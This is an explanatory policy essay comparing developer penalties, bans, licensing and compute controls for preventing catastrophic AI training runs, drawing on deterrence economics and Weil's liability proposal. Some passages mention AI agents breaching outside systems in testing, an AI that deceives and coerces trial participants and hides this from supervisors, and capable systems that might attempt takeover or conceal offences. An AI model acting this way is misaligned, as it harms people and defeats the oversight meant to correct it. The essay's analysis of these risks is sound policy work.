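# Preventing catastrophic AI development: penalties for developers compared with bans, licensing and compute controls

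## Dangerous training runs and the four kinds of rule

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. Some researchers think a future run could produce a model capable of catastrophic harm, meaning harm too large for any developer to compensate for, up to human extinction. To reduce this danger, a government can threaten developers with penalties, ban dangerous runs, require a licence before a run begins, or control the chips that a run needs. These rules would mainly affect frontier developers, the companies and state bodies that train the most capable models.

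### Training runs and FLOP

A model is a large set of numbers called weights. During training, computers repeatedly feed the model a batch of data, compare its output with the output the developer wants, and adjust the weights to shrink the difference. Once the training run ends, anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can use the model. Engineers call this inference, or running the model.

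The adjustments are all arithmetic, and the size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it. One operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. The total is a product of four quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed the run achieves × seconds

In a hypothetical training run, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, work at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days. The run uses about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP and passes 10^25 on the 29th day.

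A regulator can make this calculation before the run starts, from the developer's plans or the size of the data centre. This is the measure's main attraction, because nobody can test what a model can do until it exists. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, adds some practical reasons for regulating through chips. A supplier can withhold chips from a buyer, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Operations per second are easy to measure and report. The largest runs currently take thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power, some of which are visible in satellite images. Lawmakers can therefore set a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a training run falls under a rule.

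A compute threshold is only a proxy for danger, and the relation between the two changes as developers find ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the operations needed fall by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in about two years; at the high end, it would take about seven months to reach that point. A fixed threshold will therefore become outdated, but the range of estimates is too wide to predict how quickly with much confidence.

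### The case for stepping in before training

Many product safety rules apply when the product goes on sale, or later. If a car turns out to have bad brakes, the maker can recall it. An AI model is harder to recall because its weights are a file that can be copied. According to Barnett, the weights of the top openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Even if a government orders a developer to delete a dangerous model and the developer complies, it may be impossible to show other governments that no copy survives.

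The problem is worse because training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised processors used in AI, while a single cluster of only a few can run the finished model. In the illustrative run above, eight chips would need about 340 years to do the training that 10,000 do in 100 days. A state that watches large data centres therefore has a fair chance of noticing a frontier training run. To control the use of a model that already exists, it would also have to track very small clusters, which Barnett thinks could be prohibitively difficult.

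Rules on release also come too late to govern what happens inside the company before then. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that AI companies disclosed new incidents that month in which AI agents had breached outside systems, including government websites, during testing. These were not catastrophes, but they happened before any decision to release. A developer could also use an unreleased model to speed up its own research and build a more dangerous successor sooner. For this reason, Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to build a harmful one, or if someone could modify it to do so, even if it could not do great damage as it stands.

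Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that takes a firm position on frontier development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for an international halt to it. The point about copying does not depend on that position and would hold for any model that somebody had good reason to want gone. It does depend on training remaining much more demanding than running. Barnett describes that difference as a feature of current methods that future developments might blur, and developers can already make models more capable by letting them run for longer.

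The harder assumption is that someone can identify the dangerous run beforehand. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that preventive rules require lawmakers to predict harms, and that the rules are likely to restrict too much when a technology has so many uses. They also cite the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that safety is not a property of a model because whether an output does harm depends on the context. That seems right for a phishing email, which differs from honest marketing mostly in who sends it and why. It is less persuasive for a model that breaks into outside systems during a test, because no malicious user is involved. Still, anyone who wants to stop dangerous runs in advance has to accept stopping some that would have been harmless.

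### Before the act, after the act, after the harm

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out general terms for such choices in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993) and developed them in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003). The state can intervene before an act, after the act, or only after it has done harm. For example, the state can refuse a company permission to operate a nuclear plant, fine a hotel for opening without sprinklers whether or not there is a fire, or let the victim of a car accident sue the driver.

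Only the refusal blocks the act. The fine and the lawsuit are sanctions, which deter an act by making its expected punishment outweigh its expected gain. If the person deciding miscalculates or doesn't care, the act goes ahead.

Shavell uses an example to show why timing matters even among sanctions. Suppose an act is worth 50 to the person who commits it and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so society would be better off without the act. If the person pays only when harm occurs, the penalty deters only someone with assets of at least 500, because a 10 percent chance of losing 500 costs 50 on average. If the person is sure to pay for the act itself, assets of 50 are enough. For a gain b and a probability of harm p, a penalty for harm deters only people with assets of at least b/p, while a penalty that is certain to follow the act requires only b.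 If the chance of harm is one in a thousand, the penalty for harm therefore requires a thousand times the assets. Lawyers call someone with too few assets to pay the penalty judgment-proof, and the part that person cannot pay does not deter. The example assumes that the state catches every act, which is a large assumption for a secret training run.

Shavell finds prevention more attractive when sanctions are weak because offenders are hard to find or too poor to pay. He argues that governments regulate nuclear reactors, rather than waiting to sue, because an accident could cost far more than the owner has. But he also gives two reasons why a state might prefer to wait.

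One reason is that officials may know much less than the actor about how dangerous an act is, in which case they may do better to wait for evidence from the harm it causes. Developers usually know more about their models than officials do, so this counts against early intervention in AI, at least for accidents small enough that society can recover and learn from them. It does not apply to an accident that leaves no survivors. The other reason is the cost of enforcement. A fence around a reservoir is a cheap way to prevent pollution, but putting a police officer in every car would be far too expensive a way to prevent bad driving. Frontier training runs are more like reservoirs or nuclear plants than cars, because they are few and very large. If algorithmic progress makes dangerous runs possible on small clusters, policing them will become more like policing cars.

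Shavell's basic model has a single act, but he notes that in a longer chain the state can prevent one act because of an earlier one, as when police stop someone who has brandished a gun from firing it. Building a frontier model also involves a chain of acts, in which a developer acquires chips, trains the model, uses it internally and perhaps releases it. A fine for unapproved training comes after the training but before any release, so whether a rule applies "before" or "after" the act depends on which act it is meant to stop. For a dangerous training run, that act is the training.

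### The four regimes

Penalties come in two forms. A penalty for harm is a payment or punishment that follows damage. A penalty for breach is one for breaking a rule, whether or not this caused damage. A ban forbids everyone from doing a kind of AI development, with no way to get permission. Licensing forbids such development until a regulator approves it. Compute controls are rules on who may make, buy, hold or use large numbers of AI chips, and on how the state checks that use.

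| Regime | What triggers state action | When the state acts | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for harm | Damage | After the harm | The victim or the state: that the developer caused the damage and, in many cases, that it was careless |
| Penalty for breach | A broken safety rule | After the breach, with or without damage | The regulator or prosecutor: that the developer broke the rule |
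| Ban | Evidence of a forbidden run, planned or under way | Before or during the run if the state is watching; otherwise afterwards | The state: that the run belongs to the forbidden class |
| Licensing | The developer's application | Before the run | The developer: that the run meets the standard for approval |
| Compute controls | A purchase or transfer of chips, or a report of their use | Usually before the run, sometimes long before | The buyer or owner: who it is, where the chips are and what they are doing |

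Carelessness drops out of the first row under strict liability, a duty to pay for harm caused even if the defendant took reasonable care.

The last column shows who benefits when nobody, including the developer, knows whether a planned run is dangerous. Under a penalty for harm, the run goes ahead, and nobody has to prove anything unless something goes wrong. Under a licence, the uncertainty counts against the developer, who has to satisfy the regulator first. Under a ban, it makes no difference, because lawmakers have already decided the question for a whole class of runs, rightly or wrongly. An official who controls chips may never consider the particular run.

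In practice the regimes overlap. Penalties back all of them, since a developer that defies a ban or trains without a licence can expect a fine or prosecution, and so can a chip smuggler. A ban that nobody monitors is in effect just a penalty for breach. Shavell places safety regulation both before and after the act for this reason. A restaurant may have to pass an inspection before it opens, and it can later be fined for failing to mark its exits. Liability also works at both stages, as Curl and Rozenshtein point out, because it compensates victims after the event and gives companies a reason to be careful beforehand.

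The important difference is between relying only on the threat of penalties and also checking or blocking runs beforehand. If there is only a threat, the developer makes the final decision, so one overconfident, desperate or badly informed developer is enough for a dangerous run to take place. If officials also inspect data centres or hold back chips, that developer has to get past them too. Officials can also check without blocking. An American executive order of 2023, since rescinded, required anyone acquiring or holding a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and capacity to the government. Officials would have learned from these reports where a large run could happen, but the reports alone would not have stopped one.

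### Whether a rule can be enforced

Any of these rules can look strong as written but fail in practice. Curl and Rozenshtein propose three questions for judging whether an AI rule is enforceable.

*Can anyone observe compliance?* It is fairly easy to tell whether a developer has submitted a model for review, or whether a shipment of chips has crossed a border. It is much harder to tell whether a company's internal safety practices match its public promises. For that, the state has to rely on whistleblowers, audits and investigations, which cost more and miss more violations. Between governments, this is called the problem of verification, or how a regulator or another state confirms that a rule is being kept.

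Some agency needs the legal authority, technical expertise and budget to enforce the rule. A licensing office that cannot understand the applications it receives will either approve them all or delay them all.

A small fine may not deter a company, which can treat it as a cost of doing business, and a large fine deters only if there is a meaningful chance of detection. Curl and Rozenshtein give certainty of punishment much more weight than severity. They add that courts can punish only defendants they can identify and reach, so control over chips may be more useful against foreign or anonymous actors.

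Speed of enforcement also matters when the harm could be catastrophic. A regulator can collect a fine two years after the offence and still deter the next offender, but an order to stop a training run is useless once the weights exist and someone has copied them. A regime that depends on stopping runs therefore needs officials who learn of them in time and can act within days or weeks. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that an unenforceable rule may be worse than no rule, because it creates an illusion of oversight and burdens only the companies that obey.

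As of December 2026, no US federal statute bans frontier training runs or requires a licence for them, and the safety accord that six companies signed with the White House in September remains voluntary, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three proposals before Congress that would set up a regulator to run evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but Congress has passed none of them.

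## How a penalty changes a developer's decision

In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), the economist Gary Becker treated breaking the law as an ordinary choice, in which people weigh what they could gain against what they could lose. In his view, offenders need not have unusual motives, because they may just stand to gain or lose different amounts than other people. His approach leads to a short formula for the smallest penalty that will deter a given training run, and it also shows when no penalty is large enough.

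### The basic condition

Let g be what the developer gains from a forbidden run, over and above the best lawful use of the same money and staff. Let p be the probability that the state punishes the developer, and F the penalty in money. With probability 1 − p, the developer keeps g and pays nothing. With probability p, it keeps g and pays F. On average it ends up with

(1 − p) × g + p × (g − F) = g − pF

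The run is a bad bet if this is negative, so deterrence requires

pF > g, or equivalently F > g/p

Here p is the probability that every step of enforcement succeeds. If officials have an 80 percent chance of noticing the run, a 70 percent chance of then bringing a case and a 90 percent chance of winning it, p is about 0.5.

The formula assumes that the developer cares only about the average result, which economists call risk neutrality, that it can pay F in full, and that it keeps its gain after punishment. If the state confiscates the gain, the confiscation counts as part of F. Becker used a more general version that allows for other attitudes to risk, in which a smaller penalty deters someone who dreads large losses and a larger one is needed for someone who enjoys a gamble.

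Another assumption is that the developer knows p and F. In *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the theory, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) point out that behaviour depends on what people believe these numbers to be, so a state that secretly improves its detection deters no additional violations. They also allow for mistakes by courts. Wrongful acquittals lower the expected penalty for breaking the rule, and wrongful convictions reduce the benefit of obeying it. If courts wrongly acquit 20 percent of guilty defendants and wrongly convict 5 percent of innocent ones, the penalty's deterrent effect falls by a quarter.

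Polinsky and Shavell trace a related formula to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who set the fine by dividing the harm, rather than the gain as in the condition above, by the probability of punishment. Bentham's fine lets people go ahead when they gain more than the harm they cause, which makes sense for minor pollution but not for catastrophic harm. In the catastrophic case, the state wants to stop the act altogether, and it only has to make the expected penalty exceed the gain.

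### A run worth $40 billion

Take an illustrative developer with $200 billion in assets and a forbidden run worth $40 billion to it.

| Probability of punishment | Penalty must exceed | Average loss if the fine takes all $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 billion | $200 billion |
| 0.5 | $80 billion | $100 billion |
| 0.2 | $200 billion | $40 billion |
| 0.1 | $400 billion | $20 billion |

At a probability of 0.5, a fine of a little over $80 billion is enough to deter the developer. At 0.1, the fine would have to exceed $400 billion, which the developer cannot pay. A legislature could still set a fine of $400 billion, but the developer would treat it as $200 billion because it has only $200 billion to lose. Its average loss would then be $20 billion, against a gain of $40 billion. At 0.2, the average loss from a fine that takes everything only equals the gain, and below 0.2 no fine is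 large enough to deter the developer.

This is the judgment-proof problem on a very large scale. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that people with too little to lose may take up risky activities they should avoid, and may then spend too little on making them safe. Even one of the richest companies in the world can be judgment-proof if the gain, g, is large enough or the chance of punishment is small enough. A fine can work only if the chance of punishment is at least g divided by the developer's assets, which is 0.2 here.

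That minimum doubles to 0.4 if the developer moves half its assets to related companies that the court cannot reach. If the fine is due in five years, a company that discounts future costs at 10 percent a year treats the $200 billion as $124 billion today, so the minimum becomes 0.32. The minimum falls to about 0.17 if the developer still holds the $40 billion when judgment comes and the court can seize that too.

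### What prison adds

The people who run a company can be sent to prison. Shavell lists criminal liability among the remedies for the judgment-proof problem, because someone willing to risk a company's assets may still fear prison. Polinsky and Shavell would use fines first, up to the offender's entire wealth, because fines only transfer money, while prisons are expensive to run. They would add prison only if the extra deterrence prevents enough harm, and deterring a catastrophic training run would easily meet that condition.

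Becker included prison in the same formula by converting it into money. The cost is the prisoner's lost earnings plus the value the prisoner puts on lost freedom and consumption, so the same sentence usually costs more for someone who could earn more outside prison.

Prison also changes the comparison, because the threat has to outweigh an individual's gain rather than the developer's. Suppose the chief executive owns 2 percent of the illustrative developer, so the run is worth $800 million to that person. At a 0.1 probability of imprisonment, the threat works only if the executive would give up more than $8 billion to stay out of prison. The threat may work better than that implausible-sounding figure suggests, because another $800 million may add little to the life of someone who is already a billionaire, while ten years in prison would take away a great deal.

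The threat of prison may also help deter lower-level employees. Polinsky and Shavell observe that an employer can discipline its staff only with money, which is a weak deterrent for someone who has little of it. An engineer who could go to prison has a reason to refuse an instruction that the company would be willing to give.

The difficulty is again the probability of punishment. Prosecutors need stronger evidence and more resources to convict senior people. The University of Virginia's Darden business school reports research in which executives were 23 percent less likely to face criminal prosecution than other employees who had committed similar white-collar crimes. Buell's *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud* disputes the popular idea that corporate crime persists mainly because governments lack the will to jail managers, drawing on more than 100 prosecutions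 since the 2008 financial crisis.

### Certainty and severity

In the basic condition, doubling the probability of punishment has the same effect as doubling the penalty. This implies that a state could save money by catching few offenders and punishing them very harshly, but the evidence on crime mostly suggests that making punishment more likely deters people more than making it harsher.

In *Deterrence*, Daniel Nagin of Carnegie Mellon University identifies five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. Two examine what happens when young people become legal adults and face much harsher courts. Lee and McCrary followed individual criminal histories in Florida and found almost no drop in offending at 18. Hjalmarsson used a national survey and found that young men who came of age put their chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher but did not clearly change their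 behaviour. Raphael and Ludwig compared Richmond, Virginia, which had introduced heavier federal sentences for gun crime, with similar cities and found no effect on gun homicides.

Helland and Tabarrok found that the threat of a long sentence deterred crime in California, where a third serious conviction could mean 25 years or more. People with two serious convictions had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than comparable people who had been tried for a second serious offence but convicted of a lesser one. Even there, the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. The largest effect was in a randomised trial by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski, in which people with unpaid court fines were much more likely to pay when the alternative was a short but nearly certain spell in jail.

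The evidence on policing is stronger. In one randomised experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols at high-crime locations, and calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent. Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. He adds that police deter crime mainly by being present before it happens. Durlauf and Nagin likewise find little evidence that severity deters crime and very substantial evidence that certainty does.

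The gap has more than one explanation. Becker thought it implied that offenders, on balance, like risk. Nagin puts more weight on the informal costs of arrest, such as lost jobs and the disapproval of friends and family, which follow even if the sentence is light. A frontier developer might lose customers and staff in the same way. The last example shows another reason: once a fine takes everything the company has, the state can strengthen the threat only by raising the probability of punishment. Curl and Rozenshtein conclude that spending on monitoring AI developers may do more than higher statutory penalties, and that well-publicised cases may matter more for their effect on other companies' expectations than for their effect on the defendant.

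### Studies of companies

Almost all of this research concerns individuals, and much of it concerns street crime. There is some reason to doubt that corporate offenders respond the same way. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply, but fraud rose less.

The most thorough study of companies is *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a systematic review by Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014). They found 265 eligible studies, ranging from experiments and surveys about hypothetical offences to statistical comparisons of companies' records, and averaged the results where enough were comparable. The table gives their averages for offending by companies, from studies that compared companies at a single point in time. Positive numbers mean less offending. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and group differences are in standard deviations.

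| Measure | Type of result | Studies | Average effect | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Group difference | 5 | 0.021 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Punitive sanctions | Correlation | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punitive sanctions | Group difference | 5 | 0.204 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Correlation | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Group difference | 8 | 0.871 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
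| Several measures together | Correlation | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Punishment alone had no clear effect. Combinations of measures did, but their correlation with offending was 0.114, which accounts for about 1 percent of the variation. The figure of 0.871 for regulatory policy is large, but a bigger set of studies, using correlations, points slightly in the opposite direction. The review is also inconsistent about regulatory policy, since its opening summary counts none of the company-level effects as statistically significant. Across all levels of analysis, 4 of the 25 averages were significant.

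This evidence is weak. Most of the averages come from fewer than ten studies, and the less rigorous designs tended to show more deterrence. Companies that regulators inspect often may also be the ones they already suspect, which would hide a real deterrent effect. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, an empirical study in the Texas Law Review, notes that the US government does not measure the rate of corporate crime, so researchers have to rely on proxies.

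Later work has not settled the matter. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) narrowed the material to 80 effects from 58 studies and found that, among single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and not consistently. Members of the same team (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018) then used their own data in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* to argue that averaging studies is problematic for a subject as loosely defined as corporate crime.

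The lack of a clear effect does not show that heavy penalties fail, because the studies may mostly have tested weak threats. Simpson and colleagues remark that corporate offenders generally run a low risk of detection and receive mild punishments. Coffee (2022) makes a similar complaint about American enforcement in *Crime and the Corporation*, writing that even record fines seldom move a company's share price. That may sometimes be because investors already expected the fine, but the pattern would not hold for a penalty close to the illustrative developer's whole worth.

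### A few companies and a few decisions

A frontier developer differs from a car thief, and from most of the companies in these studies, in ways that could make penalties more or less effective. It has lawyers and analysts who can estimate the chance and severity of punishment, so the basic condition may describe its decision fairly well. Its large runs are also hard to hide, so a high probability of detection is at least possible. However, a developer may face a decision about a catastrophic run only once or twice, with no record of enforcement to go by, whereas thieves learn the odds from experience and from each other. It may also reasonably doubt that a government would destroy one of the country's most valuable companies.

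Penalties for catastrophic AI development also have to meet a higher standard than penalties for ordinary crime. A police force that cuts crime by 10 percent has done well. But if five developers each consider a catastrophic run, and a penalty has a 90 percent chance of deterring each one independently, there is still a 41 percent chance that at least one goes ahead. The evidence supports spending on detection before raising fines further, but nothing in it suggests that penalties alone could achieve the near-perfect compliance that a catastrophic risk requires.

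### Developers who doubt the danger

The less likely a developer thinks harm is, the less a penalty for harm deters it. Even if the state were certain to punish any harm and take all $200 billion, the penalty would deter the $40 billion run only if the developer thought harm was more than 20 percent likely. A developer that puts the chance at 1 percent expects to lose $2 billion, and one that puts it at 0.1 percent expects to lose $200 million, so both go ahead.

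The threat of a penalty affects a developer's decision through the developer's own estimate of the risk, not the true risk. If estimates vary, the threat will tend to stop the cautious developers and leave the most optimistic to proceed, including those who are optimistic because they have made a mistake.

A penalty for breach avoids most of the problem. If the developer expects a $100 billion fine with probability 0.5 for starting the run, its expected loss is $50 billion, however likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Optimism may still have some effect. A developer that is sure its model is safe may expect a court to agree and be lenient, or may persuade itself that a vaguely worded rule does not cover the run. Persuading itself is harder if the rule sets a limit in FLOP than if it prohibits unreasonable risk. Optimism can also raise g, because a developer that sees no danger to itself will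 value finishing the model more.

### Developers who expect to outgrow the state

A penalty works only if the state is still able to impose it. A developer might believe that a successful run would give it enough money, political influence or technical advantage to avoid punishment. If it gives this a probability of s, the chance of punishment is the chance of detection and conviction multiplied by 1 − s. With certain detection and conviction, the loss of all $200 billion stops deterring the $40 billion run once s reaches 0.8. If the chance of detection and conviction is 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.6.

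Those would be bold beliefs for a company to hold, but the numbers probably understate the problem. A training run that could put a developer beyond the reach of the law would be worth far more than $40 billion to it and would also be less likely to be punished. Rivalry between developers can raise the gain further. Prison sentences would not solve this problem, because the same state would have to enforce them.

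Even without a dramatic breakthrough, a developer might discount a penalty because it expects to gain enough influence to weaken enforcement. Curl and Rozenshtein cite the legal scholar Tim Wu's argument that concentrated industries gain outsized lobbying power and capture their regulators, and they apply it to AI developers that might become influential enough to weaken their own oversight. Such a developer would only have to delay a case or get a lenient settlement. It is hard to know from outside whether any developer reasons this way. If one does, the state's best chance is to punish it while the training run is still under way, before the run has made anyone more powerful.

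### Small breaches and large ones

A developer chooses how far to break a rule as well as whether to do the run, and penalties affect both choices. Economists call it marginal deterrence when a heavier penalty for the worse offence persuades an offender to stop at the lesser one. Polinsky and Shavell use the example of a kidnapper deciding whether to kill the victim. If both crimes carry the same sentence, the kidnapper has no legal reason to spare the victim.

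As an illustrative AI example, suppose the law caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP. Going slightly over is worth $5 billion to the developer, going ten times over is worth $40 billion, and the probability of punishment is 0.5. A flat fine of $100 billion for any excess costs $50 billion on average, which should deter both breaches. But a developer that has already gone slightly over, through carelessness or because it misjudged the odds, can gain another $35 billion by carrying on to the larger breach, without risking a larger fine. If the fine is instead $20 billion for the small breach and $100 billion for the large one, carrying on adds $40 billion to the average penalty, so the developer does better to stop.

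This requires a large enough gap between the two fines, which is harder to achieve when the probability of punishment is low. At a probability of 0.2, the fine for the small breach must exceed $25 billion and the fine for the large one must exceed $200 billion, which is all the developer has. Lawmakers could widen the gap by lowering the fine for the small breach, but that fine would then no longer deter it. Polinsky and Shavell suggest putting more effort into detecting the worse offence instead. They also suggest that offenders who report themselves should pay slightly less than the expected fine for keeping quiet. In this example, a developer that noticed a small excess and faced a 0.5 chance of a $20 billion fine would be willing to report it if the penalty for doing so were slightly under $10 billion.

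The same reasoning counts against ruinous penalties for every breach. A developer that already faces bankruptcy, and prison for its managers, risks no further punishment by finishing the training run or hiding a copy of the weights. If it also believes the finished model could protect it from punishment, it may see finishing as its only escape.

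## Liability for harm when the worst harm cannot be compensated

Tort law lets people sue whoever harmed them. The usual remedy is compensatory damages, a payment meant to leave the victim as well off as before. The prospect of paying also gives companies a reason to be careful, but that reason is much weaker when the harm would be catastrophic. Nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Victims and courts might survive a lesser disaster, but the company responsible would go bankrupt long before it had paid the full damages.

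Suppose the run from the previous section, worth $40 billion to the developer, has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 trillion, 25 times the run's value to the developer. But the developer has only $200 billion to lose, so its expected liability is at most $2 billion and it goes ahead. It also has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 trillion or $100 trillion. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, makes the same point in an essay for Noema, using the example of a company whose system kills a million people.

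### Negligence and strict liability

Even when a developer can afford to pay, an American victim usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Gabriel Weil expects this to be difficult (AXRP interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, 2024), because the victim would have to name a precaution that would have prevented the injury, and nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. Courts are also unlikely to find that a developer should never have built a model, although that finding matters most for a dangerous training run. Similarly, after a road accident, they ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk.

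Product liability has a similar gap. It applies to things a company sells, so it would miss a model the developer uses only internally. Strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness, already covers a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that frontier development could conceivably join them, but that courts are generally reluctant to add to the list.

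### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes making developers strictly liable for the harm their systems cause and requiring them to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to self-insure could not deploy the model. Weil has also suggested requiring insurance before training. The requirement would have to apply at that stage to prevent a dangerous training run.

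The most unusual part of Weil's proposal is its use of punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation for the victim's loss to punish or deter. No court can collect after a catastrophe, so Weil would have courts charge developers for the risk of one earlier, when a system causes a limited accident that could easily have been much worse.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, at a cost of $100,000 each, so compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

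Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula for the punitive damages S that one plaintiff receives:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, judged by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the system.
- C_P is the plaintiff's own compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm to be expected from the system. Their ratio sets the plaintiff's share.
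- E_P measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, it equals 1. If they cut that risk by only 10 percent, it equals 0.2. E_A is the average of this measure over all the compensable harms.

The last ratio raises the award for accidents whose causes resemble those of a catastrophe and lowers it for other accidents. In the clinical trial the ratio is 1, so each plaintiff gets $20 million, a hundredth of $2 billion.

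That award is large enough only if some such accident was certain in advance. If a warning shot has a 10 percent chance, the award must be ten times as large, or the developer will expect to pay only a tenth of the harm it risks. The formula corrects for this by defining C_T as the harm expected in advance. But Weil also suggests estimating C_T from the harm that actually happened, which would remove the correction.

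To estimate N, Weil would have evaluators list ways the system could cause a catastrophe. For each, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of causing it and the chance that, if capable, it would. The sum of the expected harms would be a minimum, because the list might be incomplete. Evaluators could use the accident to choose what to examine, but they could not raise their estimates because of it, since the developer did not know about the accident when making its decision.

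### The $40 billion run again

Now suppose the run worth $40 billion also has a 10 percent chance of producing a warning shot. To charge the developer for the full $1 trillion of expected harm, the court would have to award $10 trillion after a warning shot. The developer can pay only $200 billion, so its expected liability is 10 percent of that, or $20 billion. This is ten times as much as under ordinary liability but only half the run's value, so the developer goes ahead. Liability would deter the developer only if the probability of a warning shot were above 20 percent.

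The proposal does more to encourage precautions. Suppose a $5 billion safety measure would halve the chance of both the warning shot and the catastrophe. Under the proposal, the measure would cut the developer's expected liability from $20 billion to $10 billion, so the developer would buy it. Under ordinary liability, it would save the developer only $1 billion, so the developer would not buy it, even though it would spare everyone else $500 billion of expected harm.

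However, the limit on what the developer can pay also distorts its choice of measures. The table compares three measures that cost $5 billion each. It leaves out the minor harm done by the warning shot and anything a court could collect after a catastrophe under Weil's proposal.

| Measure | Fall in expected catastrophic harm | Developer saves under ordinary liability | Developer saves under Weil's proposal, paying at most $200 billion | Developer saves if it could pay any award |
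|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves both risks | $500 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion | $500 billion |
| Halves only the risk of a warning shot | None | None | $10 billion | None |
| Halves only the risk of catastrophe | $500 billion | $1 billion | None | $500 billion |

If the developer could pay any award, it would gain nothing from a measure that halved only the chance of a warning shot, because the award for each one would double. But if it can pay at most $200 billion, its payment cannot double, so the measure saves it $10 billion without making anyone safer. The developer also has no reason to buy the measure that halves only the risk of catastrophe, because an award of $5 trillion would ruin it as surely as one of $10 trillion. On these figures, the formula works as designed only when the chance of catastrophe is below about 1 in 5,000. For larger risks, it rewards developers for preventing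 warning shots and protects the public only to the extent that the same measures also prevent catastrophes.

### Catastrophes without warning shots

Weil acknowledges that developers and their insurers may take too much risk if they are confident that warning shots are unlikely, and that the cheapest ways of preventing small accidents may do little to prevent large ones. He sees no strong reason to expect either problem. In his view, the small accidents don't have to happen, because the expectation of paying for them is enough to change a developer's behaviour. But in *The limits of liability* (2024), he accepts that his mechanism would not work for catastrophes that give no warning.

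In the example, the $5 billion measure is worth its price only if the chance of a warning shot is at least 5 percent. Whether the chance is that high for real systems depends on how they fail. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, worried about systems that either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil answered that a system might try to take over and fail, or might want some immediate result even if it gets caught. His answer is plausible for systems of middling ability but less reassuring for a very capable system that understands what will happen if someone notices its first offence. That kind of system is probably the most dangerous.

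### Proof, delay and optimism

Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that tort law should support regulation but cannot replace it, partly because a victim must connect the developer's actions to the model's behaviour and then to the injury. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Several companies may also have contributed to the system.

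Weil expects AI harms to be easier to trace than, say, the effects of one company's carbon emissions, though he does not claim they can always be traced. Where several companies contributed to the harm, most American states let the victim collect the full amount from any of them and leave the companies to divide the bill. Strict liability removes the argument about reasonable care, which Weil thinks makes a judge's job easier, but the victim still has to prove causation. Some chains of events are too long for a court to assign liability. Weil accepts that nobody could hold a developer liable if it published research that helped its rivals catch up, and a leading company then cut corners to stay ahead and caused an accident.

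Courts are also slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a case can take years, sometimes decades, and that most cases end in a settlement, which creates no precedent. Weil proposes legislation so that developers know the rules before the first case. This would reduce legal uncertainty, but it would not speed up the trial, and the developer might train several more models before the verdict.

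Van der Merwe and colleagues also compare the problem of overoptimistic developers to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize. Weil relies on insurance to address this problem, because it gives a more cautious company, the insurer, some influence.

He also answers the complaint that juries could never estimate the chance of a catastrophe. He argues that regulators need at least a rough estimate too, and have to make it earlier, before a failure has revealed how risky the system is. This is a fair reply to people who want detailed safety rules based on costs and benefits. But officials enforcing a simple limit on the size of training runs only have to measure the run, although lawmakers still have to judge where to set the limit.

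### Insurance

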